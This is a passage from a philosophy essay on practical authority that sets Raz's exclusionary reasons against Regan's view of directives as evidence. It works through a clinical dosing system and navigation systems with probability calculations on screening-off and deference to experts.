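Stephen Darwall, an American moral philosopher, used this gap to object to Raz. In the case that McBride quotes, Darwall has prudential reasons to provide for his retirement, and he would comply with them best by simply following a financial expert's directives. The value of making his own choices does not outweigh this benefit. Darwall stipulates that he does better by treating her as someone with the standing to tell him to do things than by treating her as an adviser who only tells him what he should do. She therefore seems to satisfy the normal justification thesis. But she has no right to his obedience, and if he ignores her he is only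 being imprudent.

In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) argues that the normal justification thesis provides "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. A man offered £1,000 to believe that the earth is flat has a reason to want the belief but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, a person may have good reasons to treat an expert as an authority although the expert isn't one. Darwall agrees with Raz that genuine directives exclude some of their subjects' reasons, but he thinks they do so because authority involves accountability, meaning that a person with authority can legitimately demand compliance and the people under her are answerable for it.

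Darwall's objection applies to both Raz and Regan, because both explain authority by how well it guides people, and guiding people well does not give anyone a claim to their obedience. It does more damage to Raz, who said that authority involves a duty to obey. Regan made a similar complaint when he argued that a speed limit does not become a reason just because drivers do best by treating it as one. To use the objection against Regan, Darwall needs the further premise that some people really do have standing to demand obedience, and that promises, expectations and good results cannot explain that standing.

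Raz agrees that the expert has no practical authority, but he denies that she satisfies his thesis. Once she has named a fund, Darwall should believe on her word that if he is to invest in a pension fund, he should choose that one. If he believes it, she no longer knows better than he does what he should do. Raz suggests that the thesis is not satisfied when the only reason to think an instruction correct is that it represents an expert's view. He also had an easy reply available, because he had always presented the thesis as the normal way to establish authority, and in his 2010 response to Darwall he repeated that satisfying it is neither necessary nor sufficient. McBride points out that his answer does not rest on this.

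McBride draws two principles from this reply. The first is that an expert's instruction has no authority on a question if, once she has given it, she and the subject know the same things about that question. The second is that a person has authority over a subject only if the subject can know that the person knows better. The principles are connected because an expert can pass on her knowledge by instruction only to someone who can tell that she has it. McBride also notes that Raz takes the expert's instruction to be conditional. To tell Darwall outright to invest in the fund, the expert would need to know much more, presumably including whether he has debts to pay off first.

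The reply requires Raz to give up a good deal. On the original thesis, the dosing system's directives have authority over the doctor. But its message only passes on a good judgment about the dose. Once she has read and believed it, her own judgment about the dose is as good as the system's, and by Raz's later reasoning the system has no practical authority over her. In *Practical Reason and Norms* he had held that the advice of a friend who knows the stock market is an exclusionary reason. Moore reports the philosopher Ulrike Heuer's observation that Raz apparently changed his mind about this in the 2010 response.

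The reply also has a gap, because people do not always believe experts. A doctor may know the system's record, read its message and still think that the full dose is right. She does not yet share the system's better judgment, and she would do better to follow it. Raz can say that she ought to believe the message, but then her mistake is about evidence, which is Regan's diagnosis. McBride adds that, given the two principles, the thesis does not by itself make the financial expert a theoretical authority either, which is awkward because everyone agrees that she is one.

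For Raz, an instruction can still have practical authority when it does more than pass on a view. His examples are coordination and making vague boundaries exact. Drivers must all keep to the same side of the road, but which side matters much less. No expert could discover that people become fit to drive at exactly 17, but a legislature can make 17 the age. Regan had already made an exception for coordination. By 2010, Raz agreed with him that expertise alone gives people reasons for belief. They still disagreed about the remaining cases, where Raz holds that the directive itself is a reason to act.

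Raz did not adopt Darwall's alternative. He said that the two accounts were not in competition, and that although his own might leave something out, he did not think Darwall's addition would improve it.

Anyone who agrees with Darwall that some people have a basic standing to demand obedience will think that Regan's view loses something. But many duties to obey do not depend on such a standing. Regan can recognise a soldier's oath, an employee's contract and other people's reliance on both of them as sources of obligation. An authority with only expertise never had a claim to obedience, as Raz came to agree.

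### Settling disputes between people with different evidence

People can learn of the same directive and go on disagreeing if each only adds it to what he already believes. Suppose that the neighbour who uses the wall more owes either half of its cost or two thirds. He thinks it 80 per cent likely that he owes half, while the second neighbour thinks it 80 per cent likely that he owes two thirds. Both accept that the arbitrator gives the right answer in three cases out of four, whichever answer is right. If the arbitrator decides on two thirds, the rules of probability imply that the second neighbour should now be 92 per cent sure of that answer and the first only 43 per cent sure. The first neighbour still thinks it more likely that he owes half, so the two still disagree.

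An indicator-rule does not solve the problem, because the first neighbour has no reason to adopt one. He expects to be right 80 per cent of the time by trusting himself and 75 per cent of the time by trusting the arbitrator. Raz's thesis has the same problem if it is only about accuracy. If the neighbour's confidence is well founded, he conforms better to the reasons about the wall by judging for himself, so the arbitrator has no authority over him on that ground. The arbitrator must therefore be useful for something other than getting the answer right.

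Craig uses the political theorist R. B. Friedman's distinction between being "an authority" on a subject, as an expert is, and being "in authority", which means holding an office or status that entitles one to decide how other people should behave. The arbitrator is in authority over the neighbours even if he knows no more about walls than they do. Craig thinks that political authorities are often both, since they hold office and have access to information that ordinary citizens lack. He also quotes the legal philosopher Leslie Green, who holds that the state claims supremacy over every other means of social control. A good piece of evidence has no such supremacy over other evidence. A legal system needs supremacy because, if two courts issued conflicting rulings that both counted as final, the dispute would remain unresolved.

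Regan's best reply is that the neighbours have reasons to follow the award that don't depend on its being correct. If the wall cost £3,000, the first neighbour pays £500 more under the award than he thinks he owes. If another year of letters and lawyers would cost him £2,000, he does better to pay, even though he still believes the arbitrator probably got it wrong. His agreement to abide by the award and the other neighbour's expectation that he will keep to it also count in favour of paying. He can weigh all these reasons without excluding anything.

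The answer is weaker when one side can win by holding out. If one neighbour would give in rather than go to court, the other saves £500 by refusing to pay, and his agreement is the only reason against refusing. Most people have never agreed to accept what a legislature decides. For them, Regan has to rely on the value of having disputes settled and on the expectations that laws create, which are strong in some cases and weak in others.

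Raz's account has a related difficulty, because he requires that subjects be able to know that an authority is legitimate, and people who have different evidence about a wall may also have different evidence about the arbitrator. A neighbour who thinks the arbitrator incompetent will not accept that the award excludes any of their own reasons. So on both Raz's account and the evidential one, an arbitrator can settle a dispute only between people who accept him for some reason.

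Still, this is a real loss for anyone who holds that directives matter only as evidence, because no amount of evidence guarantees that people who start with very different views will end up doing the same thing. Regan's exception for coordination lets him avoid most of this loss, since neighbours trying to end a quarrel are in much the same position as drivers choosing a side of the road. But to use the exception, he must give up the comparison between authorities and experts in such cases.

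### Closing deliberation

A directive can also spare people the work of deciding. Antony Hatzistavrou thinks Raz described this effect too narrowly. In *The deliberative and epistemic dimension of legitimate authoritative directives*, he accepts the normal justification thesis but distinguishes several things that an exclusionary reason might exclude. His example is Leonidas's command that the 300 Spartans hold the pass at Thermopylae. The command may forbid them to act out of a wish to survive, which is the kind of exclusion Raz had in mind. It may also forbid them to consider an escape route when deciding where to stand. Hatzistavrou argues that legitimate directives also exclude reconsidering the matter.

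To reconsider, in his sense, is to weigh the reasons again while being willing to change one's mind. A doctor who works out a patient's dose out of curiosity, with no intention of changing it, is not reconsidering. She would be if she were ready to change the dose whenever her own answer differed.

Hatzistavrou models the idea on personal decisions. Someone who has decided to spend the summer in Santorini cannot plan the trip if he keeps reopening the decision. Settling it saves time and assures him, and anyone whose plans depend on his, that he will not change his mind. Not reconsidering is the default, and a person should depart from it only for significant reasons, such as a change in circumstances. The decision must also be valid, so merely believing that he has a reason not to reconsider does not give him one. One of Hatzistavrou's tests of validity is whether a decision improves the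 person's ability to decide well in the long run. He imagines someone who is right to oppose a set of regulations in a university senate but is left too drained by the fight to face harder decisions.

The same consideration can favour a dosing system that is no more accurate than the doctor. Suppose both are right in 95 cases out of 100, and she needs six minutes to work out a dose. With 30 patients a day, she would spend three hours on calculations that on average are no more accurate than the system's. She would also be tired by the time she saw the last patients. She has good reason to take the displayed dose without working it out herself.

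Regan can say all of this too. The lost hours and the tiredness are ordinary facts that count against doing the calculation. They are not reasons for giving one dose rather than another, and a doctor following an indicator-rule already acts without weighing. Moore similarly argues that deciding to do something doesn't add to the reasons for doing it, but that a person may still have good grounds for sticking to the decision. Like Ulysses, the person may know that he judged better beforehand than he will when the moment comes. Deciding again may not be worth the trouble, or other people may have relied on his decision.

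Hatzistavrou's point about assurance does show a limit of private rules. If a teacher tells nobody about his rule against relationships with students, it gives the students no assurance. If he announces it, they can rely on it, and their reliance gives him a further reason to keep it. But that reason comes from the expectations he has created, which Regan has always allowed to matter. So directives can still close deliberation on the evidential view. The view gives up only the idea that a directive must itself be a reason for the action to do so, and Hatzistavrou's argument does not establish that idea.

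### Whether exclusionary reasons do any work

Raz explained most of these features of authority by saying that directives exclude reasons. Moore and Himma doubt that the explanation adds anything.

Moore thinks that one idea of exclusionary reasons cannot cover everything Raz hoped to explain with it, including promises, oaths, consent, decisions, expert advice, umpires' rulings and laws. A promise, as people ordinarily understand it, changes what someone ought to do, but Moore agrees with Hurd that advice leaves people's reasons for action unchanged. He argues that advice therefore cannot exclude any of those reasons, so Raz must have meant something different by "exclusionary" when he applied the word to experts.

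Moore suggests that vows, oaths and even promises might be like advice, signs that an earlier decision was wiser than a later one will be. This is hard to believe about promises, because the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. That would make no sense if the promise were only a sign of a wise decision.

Himma supports his objection that nobody needs exclusionary reasons by redescribing Raz's examples. On his account, considering the investment offer is itself an action, and Ann's tiredness is an ordinary reason not to do it tonight. In another example, Colin has promised himself to ignore his own interests when he chooses a school for his son. The fees would force him to keep a job he wants to leave so that he can write a book. Himma reads the promise as one reason among others, strong enough that only a catastrophe for someone's well-being would outweigh it.

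Himma also argues more generally that exclusion adds a step to deliberation with no obvious advantage. He holds that reasons for action get their force from morality, self-interest or beauty, and he looks for a conflict that people can resolve only by exclusion. When two moral duties conflict, as when someone must choose between telling a friend a painful truth and sparing her feelings, people weigh one against the other. When morality conflicts with self-interest, the moral reason is heavier. For example, it would be wrong to torture someone for ten seconds in return for a trillion dollars, and nobody needs to exclude the money to see this. Himma goes on to suggest that exclusionary reasons do not exist.

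That last step does not follow, because two descriptions of a decision can both be true even if they always give the same result. Himma also disagrees with Regan about orders, since he thinks an order can be a weighty reason in its own right. But he quotes a passage from Raz that helps Regan. In it, Raz offers his account of rules as a "proposal" and says that a rule, insofar as it is a reason for an action, "merely relays" the force of the reasons on which it is based. This is very close to what Regan calls a sign, so the main difference between Raz's directives and Regan's is exclusion.

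Defenders of exclusion can reply that a single scale of weights does not always reproduce it. Suppose the hospital rule that stops a doctor from acting on her own estimate of the patient's kidney function lets her depart from the displayed dose if the patient gets even a mild rash from the drug. If the estimate would count for 10 on the scale and the rash for 2, the requirement to give the displayed dose would have to weigh more than 10 to defeat the estimate and less than 2 to give way to the rash, which is impossible. Raz's account avoids this problem because the requirement excludes the estimate but not the rash.

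Himma could answer that the requirement has a built-in exception for rashes, so the two never conflict. Regan can also explain why the exception belongs there. The system has already used the patient's blood results, and it judges kidney function better than the doctor does, so her own estimate gives her little reason to depart from its dose. The rash is different because the system had no information about it.

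## Whether a directive replaces or joins the evidence one already has

Regan's explanation of the rash depends on which information the dosing system had already used. Someone can agree with Regan that directives are only evidence and still ask why the doctor should set aside her own estimate of kidney function. She could combine the output with her estimate, as a detective combines a witness's statement with fingerprints.

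The usual objection to adding a directive to the evidence one already has is that this would be double counting, as Raz argued about the arbitrator's award. A doctor who counts a bad blood result, and then counts the message it produced as further support, counts the same evidence twice, once directly and once through a judgment based on it. On this reasoning, one of Regan's indicator-rules has to replace the reasons it sums up. Hurd disagrees. She thinks advice is one more item of evidence, which people may add to everything else they know.

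### Hurd's objection to indicator-rules

Hurd needed this reply for her own theory. She had argued that practical authority is incoherent and that laws can have theoretical authority at most, so she had to show that the same paradox doesn't arise for belief. It would arise if advice excluded the listener's other reasons for belief. His only permitted reason would then be that someone had advised him, so he would have a reason to believe anyone who told him, for example, that it was going to snow in Ecuador.

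One argument for exclusion is that advice is another person's judgment about what the evidence supports, not part of that evidence, so it seems that a listener can only accept or reject it outright. Hurd replies that an adviser's judgment is worth something because the adviser cares more about finding the truth, knows more, or reasons better than the listener, and that this makes the judgment itself a sign of the truth. A weather forecast and the look of the moon may both be reasons to expect rain, even if the forecast is based on the look of the moon.

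She finds a second argument more tempting. It applies Regan's idea of an indicator-rule to belief. Her example is a lawyer who advises a client that two witnesses should sign her will. The client could have found reasons to believe this in law books, in her friends' experience or on television. On the indicator-rule account, the lawyer's advice sums up those reasons. The client may replace them with the advice, but if she adds the advice to them, she will be more confident than she should be.

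Hurd objects that this account needs a line between summary evidence, which reports on other evidence, and the primary evidence it reports on. The best candidate she can find is the difference between signals and signs. A signal is something a person communicates on purpose, such as a forecast of snow or a defendant's confession. A sign is causally connected with what it indicates, as storm clouds are with snow and fingerprints on the murder weapon are with guilt. She grants that this difference is real but denies that signals summarize signs, because she thinks both are evidence by virtue of their causal connection with the thing in question.

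Hurd then argues that this account has an absurd consequence. If adding the forecast to the storm clouds counts the clouds twice, then adding a thermometer's reading to the coldness of the day should count the coldness twice, because the reading sums up the coldness. The ice on the lake sums it up too, so nobody could add the ice either. The coldness results from atmospheric conditions, so by the same reasoning it sums those up. Nobody could then consider the forecast, the thermometer, the ice and the atmospheric conditions together as evidence that it is cold. For Hurd, people can treat all these things as evidence of one phenomenon because they are causally connected. She concludes that an investor may likewise add a financial adviser's opinion to the stock market reports and interest rates that led the adviser to form it.

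Hurd allows that advice can end an inquiry. A patient who knows no medicine has no evidence to weigh against a doctor who tells him that only one diet will save his life. But she thinks any strong evidence can have this effect, because of a general rule of thumb that one should stop looking once the evidence is good enough compared with whatever else one might find. For example, someone who has seen a bumblebee fly can ignore arguments about whether bumblebees can fly.

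### When an output replaces a finding

The thermometer and the investor look alike, but they come apart once one asks what each piece of evidence does to a probability.

Suppose half of the patients who take a drug need a full dose and the other half need a half dose. Let H be the hypothesis that a given patient needs the half dose. The odds on H are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false, so they start at 1:1. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of finding it if H is true divided by the probability of finding it if H is false. When new evidence comes in, one multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio.

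Suppose the hospital's system for this drug displays "halve the dose" for 90 per cent of the patients who need the half dose and for 10 per cent of those who don't. The message has a likelihood ratio of 9:1, so it moves the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90 per cent. The doctor then examines the patient's ankles and finds them normal. If 25 per cent of the patients who need the half dose have normal ankles, compared with 75 per cent of those who need the full dose, her finding has a likelihood ratio of 3:1 against halving.

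The doctor should multiply the odds again only if the finding and the message are conditionally independent. This means that, among patients who need the same dose, those with normal ankles are just as likely to get the message as the others. That could be true of a system that works only from a blood sample, if errors in the blood test are unrelated to ankles. In that case she should multiply, and the odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75 per cent.

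But perhaps a nurse had already entered the state of the ankles, and the output takes full account of it. Then 90 per cent of the patients who get the message need the half dose, whether their ankles are normal or swollen. The doctor's finding should not move her, and the odds stay at 9:1. The message screens off the finding, meaning that the finding tells her nothing more once she knows the message. In general, an output O replaces a piece of evidence E when

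P(H | O, E) = P(H | O).

In words, H is as probable given the output and the evidence together as it is given the output alone.

Of 400 patients, 200 need the half dose, and the system displays "halve the dose" for 180 of them. It also displays this message, wrongly, for 20 of the 200 who need the full dose. The message is equally reliable overall in every row of the table below, and the rows differ only in who gets the 20 mistaken messages. If the system does not use ankle swelling, 15 of the 20 go to patients with normal ankles, because most patients who need the full dose have normal ankles. If it does, swollen ankles sometimes cause errors, and 15 of the 20 go to patients with swollen ankles.

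| What the system does with the ankles | Message "halve", normal ankles | Message "halve", swollen ankles |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 45 of 60 need the half dose (75%) | 135 of 140 need it (96%) |
| Uses them for about half of the patients | 45 of 55 need it (82%) | 135 of 145 need it (93%) |
| Takes full account of them for everyone | 45 of 50 need it (90%) | 135 of 150 need it (90%) |

The difference can change what the doctor should do. Suppose the drug treats a dangerous infection, and giving too little is four times as bad as giving a full dose to someone who needed half. She should then halve the dose only if she is at least 80 per cent sure that the patient needs the half dose. For a patient with normal ankles, she should be 75 per cent sure if the system did not use information about the ankles, and so give the full dose. If the system did use it, she should be 90 per cent sure,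 and so give the half dose. Two doctors with the same patient and the same message could therefore be right to give different doses because their hospitals use different systems.

Neither always following the system nor always overruling it does less harm in both hospitals. A needless full dose counts here as one unit of harm and a mistaken half dose as four. Where the system ignores ankles, following it does 60 units of harm to the 60 patients with normal ankles, and giving them all the full dose does 45. Where the system takes full account of ankles, following it does 20 units of harm to the 50 patients with normal ankles, and overruling it does 45.

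Swollen ankles favour halving the dose by 3:1. If the system has already taken full account of them, the right figure is still 90 per cent, but a doctor who multiplies the odds by three anyway will reach 27:1, or 96 per cent. Her mistake does no harm at a threshold of 80 per cent, but with a drug that required 95 per cent certainty, she would halve the dose when she should not. Double counting can also make a doctor underconfident, though it is usually described as a source of overconfidence. If she counts normal ankles a second time, she lowers 90 per cent to 75 and overrules a message that she should have followed.

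Many real cases will be like the middle row. Suppose nurses enter the ankle findings for about half of the patients and the doctor can't tell which. Normal ankles then count against halving by 2:1 instead of 3:1, so the odds in favour of halving are 4.5:1, a probability of 82 per cent, and she should just about follow the message. That holds unless she is more than about 63 per cent sure that the system didn't have the ankle findings. Perry proposed something comparable for reasons for action, in which directives change the weight of the underlying reasons but leave them in consideration.

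### Who is right about which cases

The doctor should act on P(H | O, E) in every row of the table. It is never a mistake to consider both the output and one's own evidence, but it is a mistake to treat them as independent when they are not. Hurd is therefore right that advice leaves people free to consider everything. But sometimes considering everything leads to the same conclusion as the advice alone, and Regan's view fits those cases.

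Hurd's thermometer and ice are like the blood sample and the ankles. Both are effects of the cold, and each can go wrong without the other, since the thermometer may be faulty and a warm stream may feed the lake. If the question is whether the day is cold, they are separate evidence and a person should add them. If the question is instead whether it will snow, and someone already knows the exact temperature, a thermometer reading doesn't help, because it bears on snow only through the temperature. Giving it extra weight would be double counting, as the indicator-rule account implies. Hurd's regress works only if every pair of items in the chain must get the same answer, but adding the thermometer to a known temperature can be double counting while adding the ice to the thermometer is sound.

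Her investor example mostly supports the other side. If the adviser weighed interest rates correctly in forming an opinion, an investor who hears the opinion and then adds interest rates counts them twice. If the adviser tends to give interest rates too little weight, the investor should still give them some weight, though less than without the opinion. Her lawyer example is a poor illustration of the indicator-rule account. A misprint in the client's law book doesn't affect what the lawyer knows, and a friend's experience with a will doesn't come from the lawyer. These sources can go wrong separately, so the client may well be entitled to add them together, unless the lawyer looked up the rule in the same book.

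Hurd had a stronger case when she denied that summary evidence is a distinct kind of evidence. Hedden and Dorst (2021) argue for something similar in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*. Higher-order evidence is evidence about what it is rational to think given one's evidence, and some philosophers treat it as a separate category. Hedden and Dorst argue that, on standard assumptions, almost all evidence is partly of this kind. If so, no one can divide evidence into reports and things reported and then prohibit combining the two. But screening off doesn't require this division, because it is a relation between two pieces of evidence and a question, and it can hold for ordinary physical signs as well as for advice.

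Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, argues that judgments do not always replace the evidence behind them. The contrary principle, which he calls "Judgments Screen Evidence", would be much simpler to apply, and he thinks it lies behind many views in contemporary epistemology. Some philosophers defend a related view about AI outputs. Even if the principle holds for full judgments, it fails for brief recommendations. Imagine a system that takes perfect account of the ankles and displays "halve the dose" whenever it puts the probability at 80 per cent or more. Among patients who get the message, those with normal ankles might average 82 per cent and those with swollen ankles 93, as in the middle row of the table. Both groups get the same message, so checking the ankles still gives the doctor information. This makes no difference if 80 per cent is the right threshold for her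 patient, but it does if the infection is so dangerous that she wants to be 90 per cent sure. If the system displayed its exact probability, and that probability was well founded, checking the ankles herself would add nothing.

Evidence can also screen off a directive. A message O calculated from a blood result E gives a doctor no further evidence about a hypothesis H if the doctor has the result and reads it as well as the system does, so P(H | O, E) = P(H | E).

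More often she has the message without the result. The message is then evidence of a bad blood result, and a bad result would be evidence for halving, but it doesn't always follow that the message is evidence for halving. Suppose that a warning about weak kidneys appears only for patients on dialysis, and that these patients need the full dose because dialysis removes the drug from the blood. The warning is evidence of weak kidneys, and weak kidneys are usually evidence for a lower dose, but the warning is evidence for the full dose. Roche (2018), in *Is evidence of evidence evidence?*, defends his earlier claim that the inference does hold under screening-off, where the underlying evidence would make the report of it redundant. The dialysis warning breaks this condition, because even a doctor who knew all about the patient's kidneys would learn from it that the patient is on dialysis.

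### Experts who know more and experts who reason better

Whether the doctor should be the one to combine the message with her own finding depends on why she trusts the system. Hall's *Two mistakes about credence and chance* distinguishes experts who deserve deference because they have more information from those who deserve it because they are better at judging what information supports. Hurd includes both, along with better motives, among the things that make advice worth having.

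An expert who merely has more information may still lack evidence that the listener has, and then the listener should add it to the expert's advice. For example, a doctor using a simple system that looks up blood results should also consider the rash or swollen ankles she sees. But if the expert reasons better than she does, she may be bad at combining its advice with her own finding, and she would do better to ask what the expert makes of that finding.

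With a dosing system, she can do this by typing the finding in. Suppose the system has been working from blood alone and puts the chance that the patient needs the half dose at 90 per cent. Once she enters the normal ankles, a good system should come down to 75 per cent, and the new output, unlike the old one, screens off her finding. If the display doesn't change, the output may already have reflected the ankles, or the system may have no way of using the entry. She can't tell which from the screen, although the two cases call for different doses.

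So the doctor needs to know something about the system, but she doesn't need to be able to do its job. Hurd answers a similar worry, that only an expert could recognise an expert. People can specify the conditions under which scientific research goes well without being able to do the research, and they can likewise check whether an adviser has good motives, enough time and better sources. A list of the system's inputs is information of this sort, since the doctor could at least learn from it whether ankles could have affected the output.

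### Following an expert without copying her

Philosophers have also tried to define deference to an expert precisely, in terms of how one person's probabilities should relate to the expert's. *Deference Done Right* compares three principles of deference and includes highly rational agents, objective chances and a person's own future opinions among the experts. The most familiar kind of principle, called Reflection, requires people to adopt the expert's probability as soon as they learn it. Someone who defers to a doctor in this way about a treatment, and hears her put its chance of working at 70 per cent, becomes 70 per cent sure that it will work, whatever he thought before. Reflection is therefore a form of screening off, since his own evidence no longer affects his probability.

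Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, think this demands too much. They begin with modest experts, who are not certain that their own opinions are the ones to defer to. Suppose an expert is only 70 per cent sure that she is the best judge in the room. Someone who learns that she is can't simply copy her opinions, because he is now certain of something she doubts. Under an older repair, New Reflection, he should adopt the opinions she would have if she learned the same fact.

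New Reflection allows for modest experts, but also for useless ones. In one example that Dorst and colleagues discuss, there are two possibilities, and the expert always gives a probability of 80 per cent to the false one. Someone who starts at 50 per cent for each can still satisfy New Reflection with respect to this expert, because the expert would correct herself if she found out what her own opinions were.

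A dosing system that always recommended the wrong one of two doses would provide excellent evidence, because a doctor who knew about the fault could choose the other dose and be right every time. Following its recommendations, however, would be disastrous. How informative an output is and how good it is to follow are therefore separate questions, and calling directives evidence answers only the first.

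Dorst and colleagues build their own account on the second. They propose that a person defers to an expert when, for any decision he might face, he would rather use the expert's probabilities than his own. They call this principle Value and compare it to giving someone power of attorney. They prove that it is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A system that does better on only one measure, such as the average squared error of a set of probabilities, can still be the wrong one to trust with some decisions.

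Most deference is limited to certain questions, as when people trust a weather forecaster about rain but not about old bananas. Value can then hold when Reflection fails, even if the expert has no doubts about herself. Suppose, adapting an example from Dorst and colleagues, that there are four equally common kinds of patient and only the first two need the half dose. The system gives a probability of 100 per cent that the half dose is right for the first kind, 60 per cent for the second and third, and 0 for the fourth. Half of the patients given 60 per cent need the half dose, so a doctor who knows this should read "60" as 50.

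Suppose that with this drug a needless half dose does 11 units of harm and a needless full dose does 9, so that halving makes sense above 55 per cent. Take one patient of each kind:

- A doctor who never looks at the system is 50 per cent sure about everyone. She gives four full doses, two of them wrongly, and does 18 units of harm.
- If the system decides, the first three patients get the half dose. One of them should not have, and the harm is 11.
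- If the doctor reads the display and corrects 60 to 50, only the first patient gets the half dose. The second should have had it too, and the harm is 9.

The doctor would rather let the system decide than decide without it, but she would most like to decide herself after seeing its output. A plain-language companion to the paper, *local trust*, makes the same point with a forecaster called Alice. Someone who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of rain may become 70 per cent sure on hearing Alice say 75, and still prefer her forecasts to his original guess. A reply to a puzzled reader below the post explains that Alice is an expert on rain but not necessarily on the quality of her own opinions. The listener adds no facts about the weather, only the fact that Alice is overconfident when she says 75 per cent. Similarly, a doctor who has watched a dosing system long enough may know when it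 is overconfident, even if it has taken account of everything in the patient's record.

This helps Regan more than the argument from double counting does. To justify a rule of following an authority, he needs a person to decide better by letting the authority decide than by deciding without it. That is close to what Dorst and colleagues mean by Value. The directive doesn't have to sum up everything its subject knows, so Regan's rules can make sense even where Hurd is right that the directive is one more piece of evidence. But he has compared following the authority only with doing without it. A subject who corrects the directive with what else she knows may do better than she would by either method, if she weighs the evidence well. Experiments on advice bear on whether people weigh it well.

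Sometimes nothing the doctor could find would change what she does, so she has no need to weigh anything. Hurd's rule of thumb about when to stop looking becomes exact here. If the drug calls for 80 per cent certainty, as before, and the system is right for 95 per cent of patients of each sort, its message puts the odds on the half dose at 19:1. Normal ankles would lower them to 19:3, or 86 per cent, and swollen ones would raise them. Either way she should halve the dose, so she has no reason to examine the ankles before choosing it, even though they are independent evidence. If the system is right for only 90 per cent, normal ankles would take her below 80, so she should look.

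## When a directive or an AI output changes what one should do

A message from the dosing system can't change which dose is right, but giving some instructions does change the facts that make an action right.

### Instructions that other people will follow

*Authority and Control* (Viehoff 2025, draft) describes an emergency in which one of several bystanders takes charge. She tells the first to fetch water, the second to fetch medicine, the third to watch an injured person's bleeding and the fourth to call an ambulance. Before she spoke, the fourth had no more reason to call than anyone else. Now he ought to call, because he can expect the others to be busy with their own jobs. This holds even if she knows no more first aid than he does. If she had instead sent him for the water and told the first bystander to call, he ought to have gone for the water.

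Her instruction is therefore not a sign of a reason the fourth bystander already had to make the call. Regan makes his exception for this kind of case. He thinks the directive matters only because it changes salience, meaning how much an option stands out so that people expect each other to choose it. If the other bystanders don't understand the leader's language, her words to the fourth give him no evidence that someone else will fetch the water.

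As game theorists use the term, people are in a coordination problem only if everyone involved knows the situation and wants to coordinate, knows that the others know and want this, and so on. So people may first have to recognise together that they need to act together, and Raz suggested that governments help with this as well as with choosing a solution. For example, a law that fixes one type of electrical plug gives manufacturers a type to make and lets each of them know that the others are now looking for a common type.

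Regan thinks Raz is "absolutely right" about this, and says the same difficulty explains why the decision procedure in his own book, *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), is so complex. But he denies that it turns directives into intrinsic reasons, and he thinks Raz virtually admits as much. Raz said that people are justified in ignoring a government's attempt to start a coordinating practice if the practice doesn't catch on. A directive that mattered in itself would presumably still count for something after everyone else had ignored it.

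On Enoch's account, the leader in the emergency only triggers a reason that the bystanders already had, so she exercises no authority over them. Viehoff thinks this draws the line in the wrong place, because someone who gives orders wants to settle what another person does simply by telling him, and has no reason to care whether this works through other people's expectations. He defines authority as control by mere say-so. A person has it in fact if her directives control what someone else does, and by right (*de jure*) if they control what he ought to do. On this definition, Regan's exception for coordination already implies that some directives have practical authority. Regan can accept the label, because the bystanders' reasons still come from facts that the leader brought about.

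A harder question for Regan is whether people would coordinate if they all held his view. Hurd reports an objection by the legal theorist Larry Alexander that people who know an institution is fallible will sometimes disagree with its decisions and not comply. If their mistakes are more serious than the institution's, they have reason to want an institution that demands compliance, even one that claims authority it lacks. Hurd replies that this concerns how the law should guide people, which is separate from what authority it really has. She is right that a claim to authority can be useful without being true, but she leaves open how much damage people would do if they stopped accepting it.

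### Sending drivers by two roads

The damage depends on the kind of coordination. Suppose 2,000 drivers cross a river each morning by a bridge or a tunnel, and each crossing takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. A radio station reports that the tunnel is clear, and 1,500 drivers take it. The tunnel now takes 35 minutes and the bridge 25. The report was true when the station broadcast it, but it became false because drivers believed it. If all the drivers instead follow a navigation system that sends 1,000 of them each way, both crossings take 30 minutes, down from an average of 32.5.

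Neither crossing was better for anyone until the drivers had divided, so a report on the roads alone could not have shown that the bridge was better for one driver and the tunnel for another. The system's messages produce the division, but each message hardly affects the traffic by itself. To the driver who sees it, a message is mainly evidence of the pattern that the other 1,999 messages are producing. So Regan's exception applies to the messages taken together, while his ordinary view applies to each driver's own message.

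If the pattern fails, the message no longer gives drivers a reason to follow it. Suppose a fault sends everyone to the bridge, which then takes 40 minutes while the empty tunnel takes 20. A driver who learns of the fault should use the tunnel. When the system works, a driver who ignores it loses less than a second, because one more car barely slows the tunnel. If 300 drivers leave the bridge for the tunnel, the tunnel takes 33 minutes and the bridge 27, so they have a reason to go back. Alexander's worry matters little here, because people who trust their own judgment too much bear the loss themselves.

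It has more force when following the instruction costs the driver something. Suppose 2,000 drivers choose between a ring road, which always takes 30 minutes, and a lane, which takes 10 minutes plus one for every 100 cars. If each driver picks the faster route, they will all end up in the lane, which will then take 30 minutes too. A system that sends half of them by the ring road cuts the lane's time to 20 minutes and the average to 25. But any driver sent by the ring road could save about ten minutes by disobeying.

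If a driver reads "take the ring road" as evidence about her own quickest route, the message misleads her, because it indicates what is best for the drivers as a group. In *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, Cyr raises the question of what a system is trained to optimise as a difficulty for Raz's dependence thesis, which holds that an authority should base its decisions on its subjects' own reasons. A driver needs to know what the system is trained to optimise to know what its message is evidence of.

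Even if she knows the answer, she may ask why she should be the one to take the slow road. Her car would delay each of the 1,000 drivers in the lane by six tenths of a second, or ten minutes in all, which is about what she would save. The total time therefore gives her no reason to comply. Fairness does, at least if drivers take turns using the lane. Everyone then averages 25 minutes, and someone who always uses the lane benefits from the time others give up without giving up any of their own. Regan can accept this reason, because it exists only as long as other drivers take their turns. But it has little to do with salience, so his explanation of coordination needs to cover more than his example.

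### Consent

The drivers owe each other something without having agreed to anything. Someone who does agree to follow instructions seems to gain a further reason to follow them. Raz held that consent, if it works, creates an obligation by being intended to create one. Regan doesn't object to the self-reference in this idea, but he says someone still has to explain why the act succeeds, and that it is circular to argue that consent binds because it would be good if it did. An act doesn't generally have an effect just because the effect would be useful, as when an apology fails to mend a broken window.

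Raz's general account of normative powers openly has the form that Regan rejects. In a passage from *The Roots of Normativity* (2022) that Viehoff quotes, Raz says that people have such a power when they change what someone ought to do because it is desirable, all things considered, that they should be able to. Raz can answer that although physics determines what mends a window, what people owe each other may well depend on which practices are good for them. Regan would want a further argument for that claim, as he did about the speed limit. He found Raz's argument about respect for law more promising, since it might not depend on the claim that such a reason would be good.

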